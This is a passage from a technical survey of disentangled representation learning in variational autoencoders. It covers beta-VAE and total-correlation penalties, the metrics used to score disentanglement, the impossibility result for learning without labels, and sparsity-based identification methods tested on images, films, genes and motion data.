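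This $\beta$ is the weight $b$ of the linear example in the previous section. Higgins and colleagues argued that because the prior treats the latent variables as independent, a stronger pull towards it should favour independent variables. And if the data come from a few independent factors, describing an image by those factors uses a limited channel efficiently. They tested this hypothesis by experiment.

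The beta-VAE paper introduced a score for this test. It encodes pairs of images that share one factor while the others vary at random. The latent variable for the shared factor should hardly differ within a pair. A linear classifier predicts the shared factor from the average differences between the paired encodings, and its accuracy is the score. On dSprites, a beta-VAE with $\beta=4$ scored 99.23% and a plain VAE 61.58%. Principal components analysis scored 84.9%, well above the plain VAE, although it isn't generally considered a good way to disentangle shapes.

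The score looks odd given that last number, and Kim and Mnih found a clear fault in it. They show a beta-VAE that uses three latent variables for the two positions and the size, does not encode the angle, and still scores 100%. The classifier identifies each of the three encoded factors by the small difference in its latent variable, and predicts the angle when none of those differences is small. Kim and Mnih's replacement rescales each latent variable and then finds the one that varies least while a factor stays fixed, so a factor with no variable of its own now lowers the score.

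The beta-VAE gains disentangling but reconstructs its data less accurately. In the linear example, raising the weight from 1 to 5 switched off the direction with variance 4. Higgins and colleagues found that a large $\beta$ likewise blurred reconstructions of images and lost factors that change only a few pixels. Raising $\beta$ further eventually undoes the disentangling too, because a network with too little capacity to represent each factor separately has to pack several into one variable. The best value is therefore intermediate, and ranged from 4 on dSprites to 250 on CelebA.

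### Penalising dependence alone

Why should the penalty fall on information at all, if the aim is to keep the variables independent? To separate the two, pick a training image at random, encode it and take a draw. The distribution of such draws over the whole collection is the aggregate posterior, $q(z)$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, show that the KL term, averaged over the training images, is the sum of three parts:

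$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{distance of each variable from the prior}} .$$

The information part measures how much can be learned from a draw about which image it came from. The total correlation measures how far the joint distribution of the latent variables is from the one they would have if they were independent, and it is zero only when they are independent. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, it equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.8 gives about 0.51 nats.

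The beta-VAE multiplies all three parts by $\beta$. Chen and colleagues' beta-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-I(x;z)-\beta\,\mathrm{TC}(z)-\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE subtracts the total correlation, $\mathrm{TC}(z)$, weighted by $\gamma$, from the evidence lower bound. The bound already subtracts this term once, so FactorVAE with weight $\gamma$ has the same objective as beta-TCVAE with $\beta=1+\gamma$.

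The methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on every training image at once. FactorVAE takes a batch of draws and shuffles each latent variable separately across the batch, which removes any dependence between the variables. It then trains a second network to distinguish shuffled draws from unshuffled ones and computes the estimate from the odds that network assigns. On dSprites this estimate was consistently too low, although the true total correlation still fell during training. The beta-TCVAE estimates the total correlation from the batch with a weighted formula, so it needs no second network, but its estimate is also biased.

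Both methods reconstruct the data more accurately than the beta-VAE at the same level of disentanglement. In Kim and Mnih's tests on dSprites, FactorVAE's best setting scored about 0.82 on their disentanglement measure, averaged over ten runs, and the beta-VAE's scored about 0.73, with a reconstruction error near 45 for both. On a dataset of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had the lower reconstruction error (3515 against 3570). Chen and colleagues found the same kind of advantage, which grew at large $\beta$, where the beta-VAE's penalty on information made its latent variables less useful. Neither FactorVAE nor the beta-VAE reliably learned a variable for shape in dSprites, where the shapes are hearts, ovals and squares, separate categories that a continuous Gaussian variable represents poorly.

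A representation can have low total correlation and still be useless. For example, the total correlation is zero if the encoder ignores the image and every latent variable matches the prior.

### Two scores and what they miss

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. The mutual information $I(z_j;v_k)$ is how much knowing latent variable $z_j$ reduces the uncertainty about factor $v_k$, in nats. For each factor, find the latent variable with the most information about it, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the factor's total uncertainty $H(v_k)$. The score is the average over the $K$ factors:

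$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k)-I(z_{\text{second}};v_k)}{H(v_k)} .$$

Horizontal position in dSprites takes 32 equally common values, so its entropy is $\ln 32\approx 3.47$ nats. If the most informative latent variable has 2.6 nats of mutual information with horizontal position and the next has 0.5, the gap for that factor is $(2.6-0.5)/3.47\approx 0.61$.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, use three numbers instead, known together as DCI. They train a model to predict each factor from all the latent variables, and record the importance $R_{ij}$ of latent variable $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$, and the disentanglement of latent variable $i$ is

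$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij} .$$

With two factors, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53, and equal shares give 0. The overall score is an average weighted by each latent variable's importance. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, and falls when several latent variables help predict the same factor. Informativeness is the prediction error.

A few idealised cases show how differently these behave. Each has two factors and three latent variables, some of which may be idle, and assumes perfect predictors:

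| Representation | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor has its own latent variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One latent variable holds both factors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two latent variables each mix both factors equally | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| One factor has its own variable, and an angle takes two (its sine and cosine) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |

MIG gives a perfect score to a single variable that holds both factors, because it doesn't measure what else a variable contains. It also lowers the score when an angle is stored as its sine and cosine, which is a sensible way to store one. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, and Eastwood and Williams note that no single latent variable with an ordinary prior can represent it accurately. The beta-VAE that scored 99.23% on dSprites used two variables for the angle, and they looked like a sine and a cosine.

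DCI distinguishes these cases, but its values depend on the predictor. Eastwood and Williams trained a beta-VAE on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle. Its disentanglement score was 0.66 with the lasso and 0.90 with a random forest, a more flexible predictor that averages many decision trees. A plain VAE scored 0.67 with the lasso and 0.86 with the random forest, so changing the predictor changed which model scored higher. Disentanglement can also stay high when the network encodes nothing about a factor, because the lasso would give every latent variable a weight of zero for that factor, and the omission would show only in the prediction error.

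Calculating either score requires the true value of every factor for a large set of images. Researchers can judge a method on dSprites because it includes these values, but a scientist with a new collection of images doesn't have them and so can't use either score to check whether a training run found the factors.

### Why unlabelled images can't settle the matter

Let $z_1$ be the square's horizontal position and $z_2$ its size, scaled so that each independently follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

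$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2} .$$

Each new variable has variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1-1)=0$. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$.

If $f(z_1,z_2)$ is a decoder for the original variables, a second decoder can first undo the rotation and then do the same thing:

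$$g(u_1,u_2)=f\!\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt2},\;\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A square of average size, one unit to the right of centre, has $z=(1,0)$ and $u=(0.71,-0.71)$, and both decoders draw the same picture. Each picture is also equally likely under both decoders. But raising $u_1$ by 1 moves the square right by 0.71 units and makes it 0.71 units bigger. However many images we collect, we can't tell from their distribution which pair of variables produced them.

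This is Thurstone's rotation problem again. In linear models, a prior that changes under rotation can solve it, because rotating independent non-Gaussian factors generally makes them dependent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that such a prior is not enough once the decoder can be any function. For two or more latent variables with any independent prior that has a density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave their distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one, almost everywhere.

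For example, two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 can be turned into two new variables that are also independent and evenly spread, but that each mix both of the old ones. The method converts each variable to a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and then reverses the first conversion. The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes roughly (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.24).

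A method that uses only images learns the same factors for both generative models, so those factors must be entangled with respect to at least one model. Locatello and colleagues note that learning disentangled factors without labels may still be possible in practice, but only if the method is built to favor some equivalent solutions over others (an inductive bias) and the real factors happen to fit that bias.

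### Twelve thousand networks

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models to find out how well the existing preferences work. They trained six methods, including the beta-VAE, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, on seven data sets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed sets the initial weights and the other random choices in training. The data sets were dSprites, three variants of it with random colours or busier backgrounds, and three collections of images of cars, toys and coloured shapes. Every network had the same architecture and ten latent variables.

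The choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. The seed therefore mattered about as much as the method. No method was consistently the best, and a run with a lucky seed at a poor setting often scored higher than one with an unlucky seed at a good setting.

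When a model disentangles the factors by luck, we may not be able to tell. Locatello and colleagues checked measures that don't need the true factors, such as the reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the evidence lower bound, and none tracked the disentanglement scores reliably. They also tried choosing the settings on one data set, where the factors are known, and using them on another. These settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 59.3% of trials when the score stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the score changed as well. When the data set and score stayed the same and only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7%.

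Higgins and colleagues suggested that, without labels, $\beta$ can be chosen by looking at traversals. This may work, and on dSprites the values they chose by eye closely matched those that scored best on their metric. But a person who keeps the runs with recognisable traversals is supplying knowledge of the factors, so the procedure is no longer unsupervised in the sense of the theorem.

The experiment also revealed a problem with the total correlation. A stronger penalty generally made random draws from the encoder less correlated, as intended, but it made the means, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated. One possible reason is that noise hides the dependence in the draws. For example, two nearly unused latent variables could have perfectly correlated means, each with a variance of 0.01, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.99. Their draws would have a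 correlation of only 0.01.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentangled representations let later systems learn from fewer examples, and found no reliable sign of it. Few of their models were well disentangled, which weakens the result as evidence against the benefit. Their follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

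### Why VAEs often line up anyway

A plain VAE sometimes finds meaningful axes, which is surprising if rotating the factors doesn't change how well the model fits. In the linear model of Lucas and colleagues, the encoder's independent noise picks out one rotation. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives the same explanation for VAEs in general and shows how much the choice of rotation can matter.

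Their example is a linear decoder with two latent variables:

$$(x,y)\mapsto(4x+y,\;-3x+y,\;5x-y).$$

Noise of variance $\sigma_x^2$ in $x$ adds $(16+9+25)\,\sigma_x^2=50\,\sigma_x^2$ to the expected squared error, and noise in $y$ adds only $3\,\sigma_y^2$. If the means and the KL term are held fixed, we can make one variable more precise only by making the other noisier. If the product of the two variances must be 1, for example, the smallest possible added error is $2\sqrt{50\times 3}\approx 24.5$, which we reach by giving $x$ much less noise than $y$.

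After a 45-degree rotation, the two numbers become 30.5 and 22.5. Both variables then matter about equally, so there's little to gain from favouring one, and the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{30.5\times 22.5}\approx 52.4$. The VAE's error is much smaller with the original axes. The best rotation is a slight turn from those axes, which makes the decoder's two columns perpendicular and lowers the error to about 23.2.

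Rolínek and colleagues extend this to non-linear decoders, which are roughly linear for small changes. Near any image, the loss is lowest when small changes to different latent variables alter the picture in perpendicular directions. They prove this for one part of the loss, assuming that each latent variable is either precise or unused. They found that this assumption held for most of training on all five of their data sets.

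They then removed the supposed cause by letting the encoder's noise be correlated. On dSprites, a beta-VAE with independent noise had an average disentanglement score of 0.33, measured with a modified version of MIG. With correlated noise the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder with no noise. This is good evidence for the mechanism. But the alignment was only partial even with independent noise, since 0.33 is far from 1 and the scores varied a lot between runs.

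This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, because independent noise is the kind of built-in preference they say a method must have. It leads to meaningful variables when the real factors change the image in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position change the image by equal amounts, so the local argument gives no reason to prefer them over the two diagonals. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found that the position variables very often lined up with the edges of the image. This may be because the shapes' positions fill a square region, and the two coordinates are independent only when measured parallel to its sides.

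### Labels, pairs and correlated factors

A few labels can identify the true factors when unlabelled images cannot. Suppose a network has learned the two variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ above, and we know only that they are some rotation of position and size. The true position is $u_1\cos\theta+u_2\sin\theta$ for some unknown angle $\theta$. One image with a known position normally leaves two possible angles, and a second such image determines which is correct. A real encoder may also distort the factors, in ways that vary from place to place, so it would need more labels.

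Pairs of images can also rule out the rotation, without anyone measuring a factor. If two pictures differ only in the square's position, only $z_1$ changes between them in the original variables, but both $u_1$ and $u_2$ change in the rotated ones. A training objective that requires only one latent variable to differ within each pair therefore excludes the rotated variables. Successive frames of a video could supply such pairs if only one thing moves at a time. Locatello and colleagues recommended groupings of this kind, and data ordered in time, as promising directions.

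Labels can also help after training. Higgins and colleagues suggested labelling some of the factors and using a disentanglement score to choose $\beta$. With such labels, researchers can also score each trained network and discard those that had an unlucky random seed or poor settings.

Correlated factors are a harder case, and they are common outside synthetic data. Age and grey hair, for example, go together in photographs of people. If both factors are Gaussian with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, a perfectly disentangled pair of latent variables would have a total correlation of 0.51 nats, ignoring the encoder's noise. The sum and difference of the two factors, each rescaled to variance 1, would have a total correlation of zero. At $\gamma=40$, the weight that gave FactorVAE its best average on dSprites, the disentangled pair would add about 20 nats to the penalty. The objective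 therefore favors entangling the factors. Changing the latent variable for the sum would make a face older and greyer together, and changing the one for the difference would produce old people with dark hair or young people with grey.

Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentangling excludes correlated factors and that their score is unsuitable for such factors. Pairs of images still work when factors are correlated, provided someone can find or make, for example, two images that differ in age but not in hair colour.

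Recent work on realistic data relies heavily on experiments that change one thing at a time. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) review causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent factors and the causal relations between them, and so expects the factors to be correlated. They say that determining the factors uniquely requires either a restriction on the model, such as a sparse mapping, or data from several environments. In one of their two biological examples, researchers measure gene activity in single cells before and after switching particular genes off or on. In the other, researchers photograph cells before and after adding a drug.

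Records of which treatments the researchers applied take the place of labels. If a treatment shifts one true factor by one unit, only that factor's average changes directly. If the variables are rotated by 45 degrees, the same treatment shifts two averages by 0.71 each, so requiring each treatment to act on a single latent variable rules out the rotation. This is a strong assumption for living cells, because altering a gene involved in several biological processes could shift several factors at once.

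## Can extra sparsity settle which factors are learned?

Treatments that act on one factor at a time can rule out rotated factors, but many datasets have no record of treatments. The alternative is to restrict the model so that rotated factors no longer fit its form. A sparse mapping, in which each observed variable depends on only a few latent variables, can do this without labels, pairs or experiments, but we have to assume that the real factors act sparsely too.

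### What a rotation does to the zeros

Suppose two independent factors with variance 1 produce five measurements, which apart from noise are

$$(x_1,\dots,x_5)=(z_1,\;z_1,\;0.5z_1+0.4z_2,\;z_2,\;z_2).$$

Six of the ten possible links exist. Now describe the same data with the factors rotated by 45 degrees, so that $z_1=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$:

| Measurement | Weights on $z_1, z_2$ | Weights on $u_1, u_2$ |
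|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| $x_3$ | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.64, −0.07) |
| $x_4$ and $x_5$ | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both descriptions fit the data equally well, but the rotation raises the number of non-zero weights from 6 to 10 and their L1 norm from 4.9 to 6.4, so a penalty on either favours the original factors. A quarter turn keeps four zeros, but it only swaps the factors and reverses a sign. Any other rotation makes all four non-zero.

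### Learning which links exist

Moran and colleagues built this preference into a VAE, the sparse VAE, through the prior on its selectors, the lists that determine which latent variables each observed variable uses. Under this prior, the spike-and-slab lasso, each entry $w$ has density $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|w|}$, with either a large $\lambda_0$ (the narrow spike) or a small $\lambda_1$ (the broad slab). Training alternates between estimating the probability $p$ that each entry came from the slab and adjusting the entries under an L1 penalty of strength

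$$\lambda_1p+\lambda_0(1-p).$$

If $\lambda_0=10$, $\lambda_1=1$, and we expect half of the observed variables to use a given factor, then an entry of 0.1 has a 20% chance of coming from the slab, and the penalty's strength is 8.2. The strength falls to 1.9 for an entry of 0.5 and to about 1 for an entry of 1. The penalty therefore pushes small entries to zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged, which avoids much of the shrinkage that the ordinary lasso causes.

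Training also estimates the share of observed variables that use each factor. When that share is low, the factor's remaining links become harder to keep, so an unneeded factor can lose all of them. The method is slow because every observed variable has its own selector, and the decoder must run once per variable at every training step.

### Anchor features

A preference for zeros isn't enough to prove that only one set of factors fits, so Moran and colleagues also assume that every factor has at least two anchor features. These are observed variables that depend only on that factor, and in the same way as each other. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are anchors for $z_1$, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ are anchors for $z_2$. Nobody has to know in advance which variables are anchors.

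The proof finds them from the covariances of the data. The factors don't have to be independent, so let their correlation be 0.6. The covariances are then:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | – | 1 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | – | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $x_3$ | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $x_4$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 1 |
| $x_5$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | – |

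The variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ have their largest covariances with each other, as do $x_4$ and $x_5$. The variable $x_3$ covaries most with $x_1$ and $x_2$, but each of those covaries more with the other, so $x_3$ isn't an anchor.

This only works if a mixed variable doesn't respond too strongly. If $x_3$ were recorded in units one tenth as large, its covariance with $x_1$ would be 7.4 and the rule would pick the wrong pair. Moran and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen. They show that the assumption holds for a wide ReLU network with independent random weights, but that gives little reason to expect it to hold for genes. They also require each factor to vary more than it covaries with any other. If every news article about sport also discussed politics, for instance, an anchor word for sport would covary as much with an anchor word for politics as with another one for sport.

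Once we know the anchors, we can use the fact that the noise-free value of $x_1$ is a function $f$ of $z_1$ alone. Two models that fit unlimited data equally well must agree on that value, so $\tilde f(\tilde z_1)=\hat f(\hat z_1)$. If $\tilde f$ is invertible, we can solve for $\tilde z_1$ as a function of $\hat z_1$ alone. The models may therefore scale a latent variable differently, possibly nonlinearly, but they can't mix it with another.

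Moran and colleagues say that this conclusion also holds when the function isn't invertible, but it seems to fail in that case. Suppose both anchors for $z_1$ equal $z_1^2$, both anchors for $z_2$ equal $z_2$, and a fifth variable equals $z_1z_2$. Let $\tilde z_1$ be $z_1$ with its sign reversed whenever $z_2$ is negative. If the factors are independent standard Gaussians, $\tilde z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. In terms of $\tilde z_1$ and $z_2$, the anchors keep the same form and the fifth variable becomes $\tilde z_1|z_2|$. The two models produce the same data, but $\tilde z_1$ depends on both original factors.

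The seven-variable example that Moran and colleagues use to illustrate their method breaks a different condition, that two of a factor's anchors must be the same function of it. The anchors for $z_1$ are $z_1$, $2z_1$ and $3z_1^2$, but the sparse VAE still recovered the factors. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) relaxes the condition so that the expected values of two anchors need only be linearly related, as they are for $z_1$ and $2z_1$.

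Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, give a new proof that allows more general distributions of the factors and identifies which observed variables depend on which factors. They extend the model to several studies at once. Each gene has one selector for factors that all the studies share and another for factors specific to a study, so a researcher comparing blood platelets across diseases can see which groups of genes vary together in every disease. The two kinds of factor are hard to separate. In the linear version, a model that puts everything into the study-specific factors can fit just as well as the correct one.

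Moran and Aragam describe the subset condition, which is weaker than requiring anchors. Under this condition, no factor may affect every observed variable that another factor affects. Three factors that affect $(x_1,x_2)$, $(x_2,x_3)$ and $(x_3,x_1)$ meet it, though none has an anchor. For some classes of model, the subset condition and further assumptions are enough to identify the factors.

### Tests on simulated and real data

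Moran and colleagues tested recovery on their seven-variable example, varying the correlation between the two factors from 0 to 0.8 and using 25 data sets for each value. The sparse VAE had a higher DCI disentanglement score than a plain VAE at every correlation. When they cut both penalties to 0.001, the score fell only slightly, so the strong penalty explains only part of the advantage.

Recovery held steady for correlations up to 0.4 and then declined, although the condition on covariances allows any correlation below 1. The theorem concerns unlimited data and solutions that fit them perfectly, whereas training used a limited sample, a loss with many local optima, and a prior under which the factors are uncorrelated. Moran and colleagues found that this prior worked well, but they do not guarantee that training finds the right solution. Sparse dictionary learning, a related method used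 by Olshausen and Field, describes each input as a sum of a few learned patterns. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds solutions to this problem that reconstruct the data perfectly without recovering any of the true features.

Moran and colleagues compared the sparse VAE with several alternatives on real data. One was non-negative matrix factorisation, an older linear method that builds each data point by adding up non-negative parts. The other two sparse methods were the oi-VAE, which links latent variables to groups of measurements, and variational sparse coding, which switches most latent variables off for each input. The film data record which of 300 films each of 100,000 people rated highly. The cell data give the activity of 558 genes in 3,005 cells from the mouse cortex. For the cell data, accuracy measures how well a classifier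 predicts cell type from the learned factors.

| Method | Films: error on new data (lower is better) | Films: recall of the top 5 | Cells: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Plain VAE | 175.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Beta-VAE, $\beta=2$ | 178.2 | 0.95 | – |
| Variational sparse coding | 192.2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | 198.6 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| oi-VAE | 212.1 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

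On word counts from about 10,000 computer science abstracts, the sparse VAE again had the lowest error (negative log-likelihood), 245.0 against 252.6 for the next best method.

These good results suggest that a sparse mapping suits films and words. They are weak evidence of identification, because a model with rotated factors would predict new data equally well. Moran and colleagues also made training sets in which half of the topics nearly copied the other half, and tested on data where they did not. The sparse VAE beat the plain VAE by 2.2 when training and test data differed least, by 3.1 in the middle case and by 2.2 when they differed most, so its advantage did not grow consistently as the data shifted.

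The selectors give readable lists. One factor's strongest links were to *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*, and another's were to animated children's films. But non-negative matrix factorisation produced similar groups (one had *Alien*, *Aliens*, two *Terminator* films and *Blade Runner*), and nobody knows the true factors behind people's taste in films.

### Body parts and brain regions

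Measurements often fall into natural groups, such as the angles of one joint. *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis* (Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues, 2018) introduces the oi-VAE for such data. Each group has its own decoder network, whose input is the latent variables multiplied by a small weight matrix specific to that group. If column $j$ of the matrix is zero, latent variable $j$ has no effect on the group.

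A group lasso penalty removes whole columns. After each training step, it shortens every column by a fixed amount and sets any column shorter than that amount to zero. If that amount is 0.1, the column (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0.24, 0.32). Training could otherwise undermine the penalty by keeping these columns tiny and scaling the result back up in the next layer, so Ainsworth and colleagues also penalise large weights in the decoders.

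The first experiment used 8-by-8 images with one bright row each, and specified which pixels belonged to which row. Each of the eight latent variables came to control one row. The second experiment used recordings of one person walking, with 59 angles grouped into 29 joints. Of the 16 latent variables, one mainly affected the left foot, lower leg and upper leg, and another the head and neck.

Three of the 16 latent variables, however, had the same three strongest joints: the thorax, the upper back and the lower back. If those three variables affect the same joints overall, rotating them among themselves changes none of the zeros, so sparsity can't determine which rotation is right. The subset condition excludes this case. Ainsworth and colleagues don't prove identifiability.

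After two training walks, the oi-VAE's log-likelihood on a new walk was −188, against −251 for a plain VAE with the same number of latent variables. After ten, the figures were 108 and 114, so the structure helped mainly when data were scarce. Both models did much worse on a brisk walk, and their scores fell with more training. After one training walk the oi-VAE scored −198,663 and the plain VAE −723,795, but after ten they both scored about −19.3 million. Neither model learned a description of walking that carries over to a faster pace.

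Ainsworth and colleagues also applied the method to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field, from one person listening to one of two streams of sound. Of the 20 latent variables, one affected mainly regions of the dorsal attention network, which such a task should engage, and another mainly regions of the default mode network. This is encouraging because the model was given no description of these networks. But the researchers picked out two prominent latent variables from one person's recordings and compared them with networks that neuroscientists already knew.

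### A few active latent variables at a time

Ainsworth and colleagues say explicitly that they don't want sparse latent variables, because a latent variable that is usually zero doesn't reveal which measurements it affects. Variational sparse coding, a method by Tonolini and colleagues, takes the opposite view. Under its prior, each latent variable is exactly zero with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise follows $\mathcal N(0,1)$. For each input, the encoder outputs a probability $\gamma_i$ that latent variable $i$ is active, along with the usual mean and variance. The KL term becomes

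$$\sum_i\Big[\gamma_i\,\mathrm{KL}_i+\gamma_i\ln\frac{\gamma_i}{\alpha}+(1-\gamma_i)\ln\frac{1-\gamma_i}{1-\alpha}\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the ordinary Gaussian term. At $\alpha=0.1$, a latent variable that is certainly active adds 2.30 nats before it conveys any value, and one that is certainly inactive adds 0.11.

This can work for images, because no pixel needs a fixed meaning, but it is a poor fit for other data. On the seven-variable example, where both factors are always active, it did worse than a plain VAE.

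The prior also does not identify the latent variables by itself. Exact zeros do help with a linear decoder, because a 45° rotation turns (2, 0) into (1.41, −1.41), which has no zeros. But with a flexible decoder, we can leave every point with a zero where it is and swirl only the points at which both latent variables are active, without changing their distribution. The decoder can undo the swirl, so we cannot detect it from any amount of data. This prior therefore has the same problem as the priors in the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

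Stronger assumptions may be enough to settle which factors are learned. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) presents a proof that, under a particular sparse model of how the data arise, the best possible encoder with non-negative activations has neurons that each follow one latent variable. Non-negativity rules out a rotated neuron such as $(z_2-z_1)/\sqrt2$, which is negative whenever $z_1 > z_2$. It doesn't rule out $z_1+z_2$, so sparsity must do that.

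Another difficulty is that two pictures of the same digit may use different latent variables. Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, add a penalty on such differences. For every pair of training images from the same class, they compare the probabilities that each latent variable is active. The penalty for each variable is zero if the two probabilities are equal and 0.37 nats if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

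On handwritten digits, images in the same class then shared active latent variables. One latent variable controlled the thickness of every digit, and another moved the point where the strokes of a 4 or a 9 cross. On pictures of clothing, one latent variable changed the heel of boots, sandals and sneakers. These meanings come from latent traversals judged by eye. The sharing isn't surprising, because the penalty directly rewards it, but nothing in the penalty makes a latent variable mean the same thing in each image. The method also needs class labels.

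### Sparse effects of actions and time

Sparsity can also apply to how the factors change. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), by Lachapelle and colleagues, considers sequences of observations, sometimes with a record of actions. It assumes that each action affects few latent variables, or that each latent variable depends on few of the latent variables one step earlier. The observations can be images, because the method does not require the links between factors and pixels to be sparse.

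Actions work like the treatments in the previous section, where rotating the factors spread one effect over two latent variables. For time, suppose each factor keeps part of its value from one step to the next:

$$z_1'=0.9z_1+\text{noise},\qquad z_2'=0.5z_2+\text{noise}.$$

There are two links. In the rotated variables there are four:

$$u_1'=0.7u_1-0.2u_2+\text{noise},\qquad u_2'=-0.2u_1+0.7u_2+\text{noise}.$$

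A penalty on links therefore favours the original factors. But if both factors kept 0.7 of their value, and their noise had equal variance, the rotated variables would also have only two links, and the penalty would be the same for both pairs. Lachapelle and colleagues need to assume sufficient variability as well as sparsity. Their proof first narrows the possible latent variables to linear mixtures of the true ones, then uses the sparse links to undo the mixing.

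We may be able to separate only some of a real system's factors. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the theory to this case, in which some latent variables stay mixed with each other. This seems a more realistic goal than complete recovery. For example, if pushing a ball always changes both its position and its speed, we can't tell from that action alone which latent variable should represent position.

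### When the real factors are dense

Anchor features may not exist. In the white-square images, almost any pixel can change with the square's position, size or angle, so no pixel is an anchor for any of them. Gene measurements suit the model better, but one laboratory's equipment might shift every reading. Each gene also takes part in some biological process, so no gene depends on the equipment alone.

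Suppose the equipment $z_1$ raises four measurements equally, while a biological process $z_2$ raises two and lowers two:

$$(z_1+z_2,\;z_1+z_2,\;z_1-z_2,\;z_1-z_2).$$

Let $s=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $d=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. The measurements are then $1.41\,(s,s,d,d)$. Since $s$ and $d$ each have two perfect anchors, the sparse model would learn them, even though both mix the equipment with the biology. More data wouldn't help, because the two descriptions fit equally well. The theorem establishes that at most one description of the data has anchors, up to harmless changes, but it doesn't establish whether the real factors had any.

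Moran and Aragam consider separating meaningful factors from nuisances of this kind an open problem, and mention models that allow both sparse and dense effects as a promising approach. They also point out that identifiable factors needn't be meaningful, since principal components are well defined but often hard to interpret.

Even when the assumptions hold, a sparse decoder doesn't produce a sparse encoder. Take the first example again, with independent factors and a noise variance of 0.5. The formula for the linear encoder gives

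$$\mu_1=0.37x_1+0.37x_2+0.17x_3-0.03x_4-0.03x_5 .$$

The measurements $x_4$ and $x_5$ don't depend on $z_1$, but they help determine how much of $x_3$ came from $z_2$. The equation for $\mu_2$ also uses all five measurements, so the best encoder has ten links, while the decoder has six. The sparse VAE's encoder is an ordinary dense neural network.

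## What have networks with few factors revealed about physical systems?

Physical systems are a good test of learned factors because we already know which quantities matter for a pendulum or a planet. This knowledge also makes the results easy to overrate. Someone who trains a network with few latent variables on a physical system may claim that that many numbers are enough to describe it, that the numbers are quantities a physicist would recognise, or that the network has found the law connecting them. Each claim needs its own evidence. A researcher who knows the physics can also unintentionally supply part of the answer, for instance by choosing the width of the bottleneck.

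### Asking a network about a pendulum

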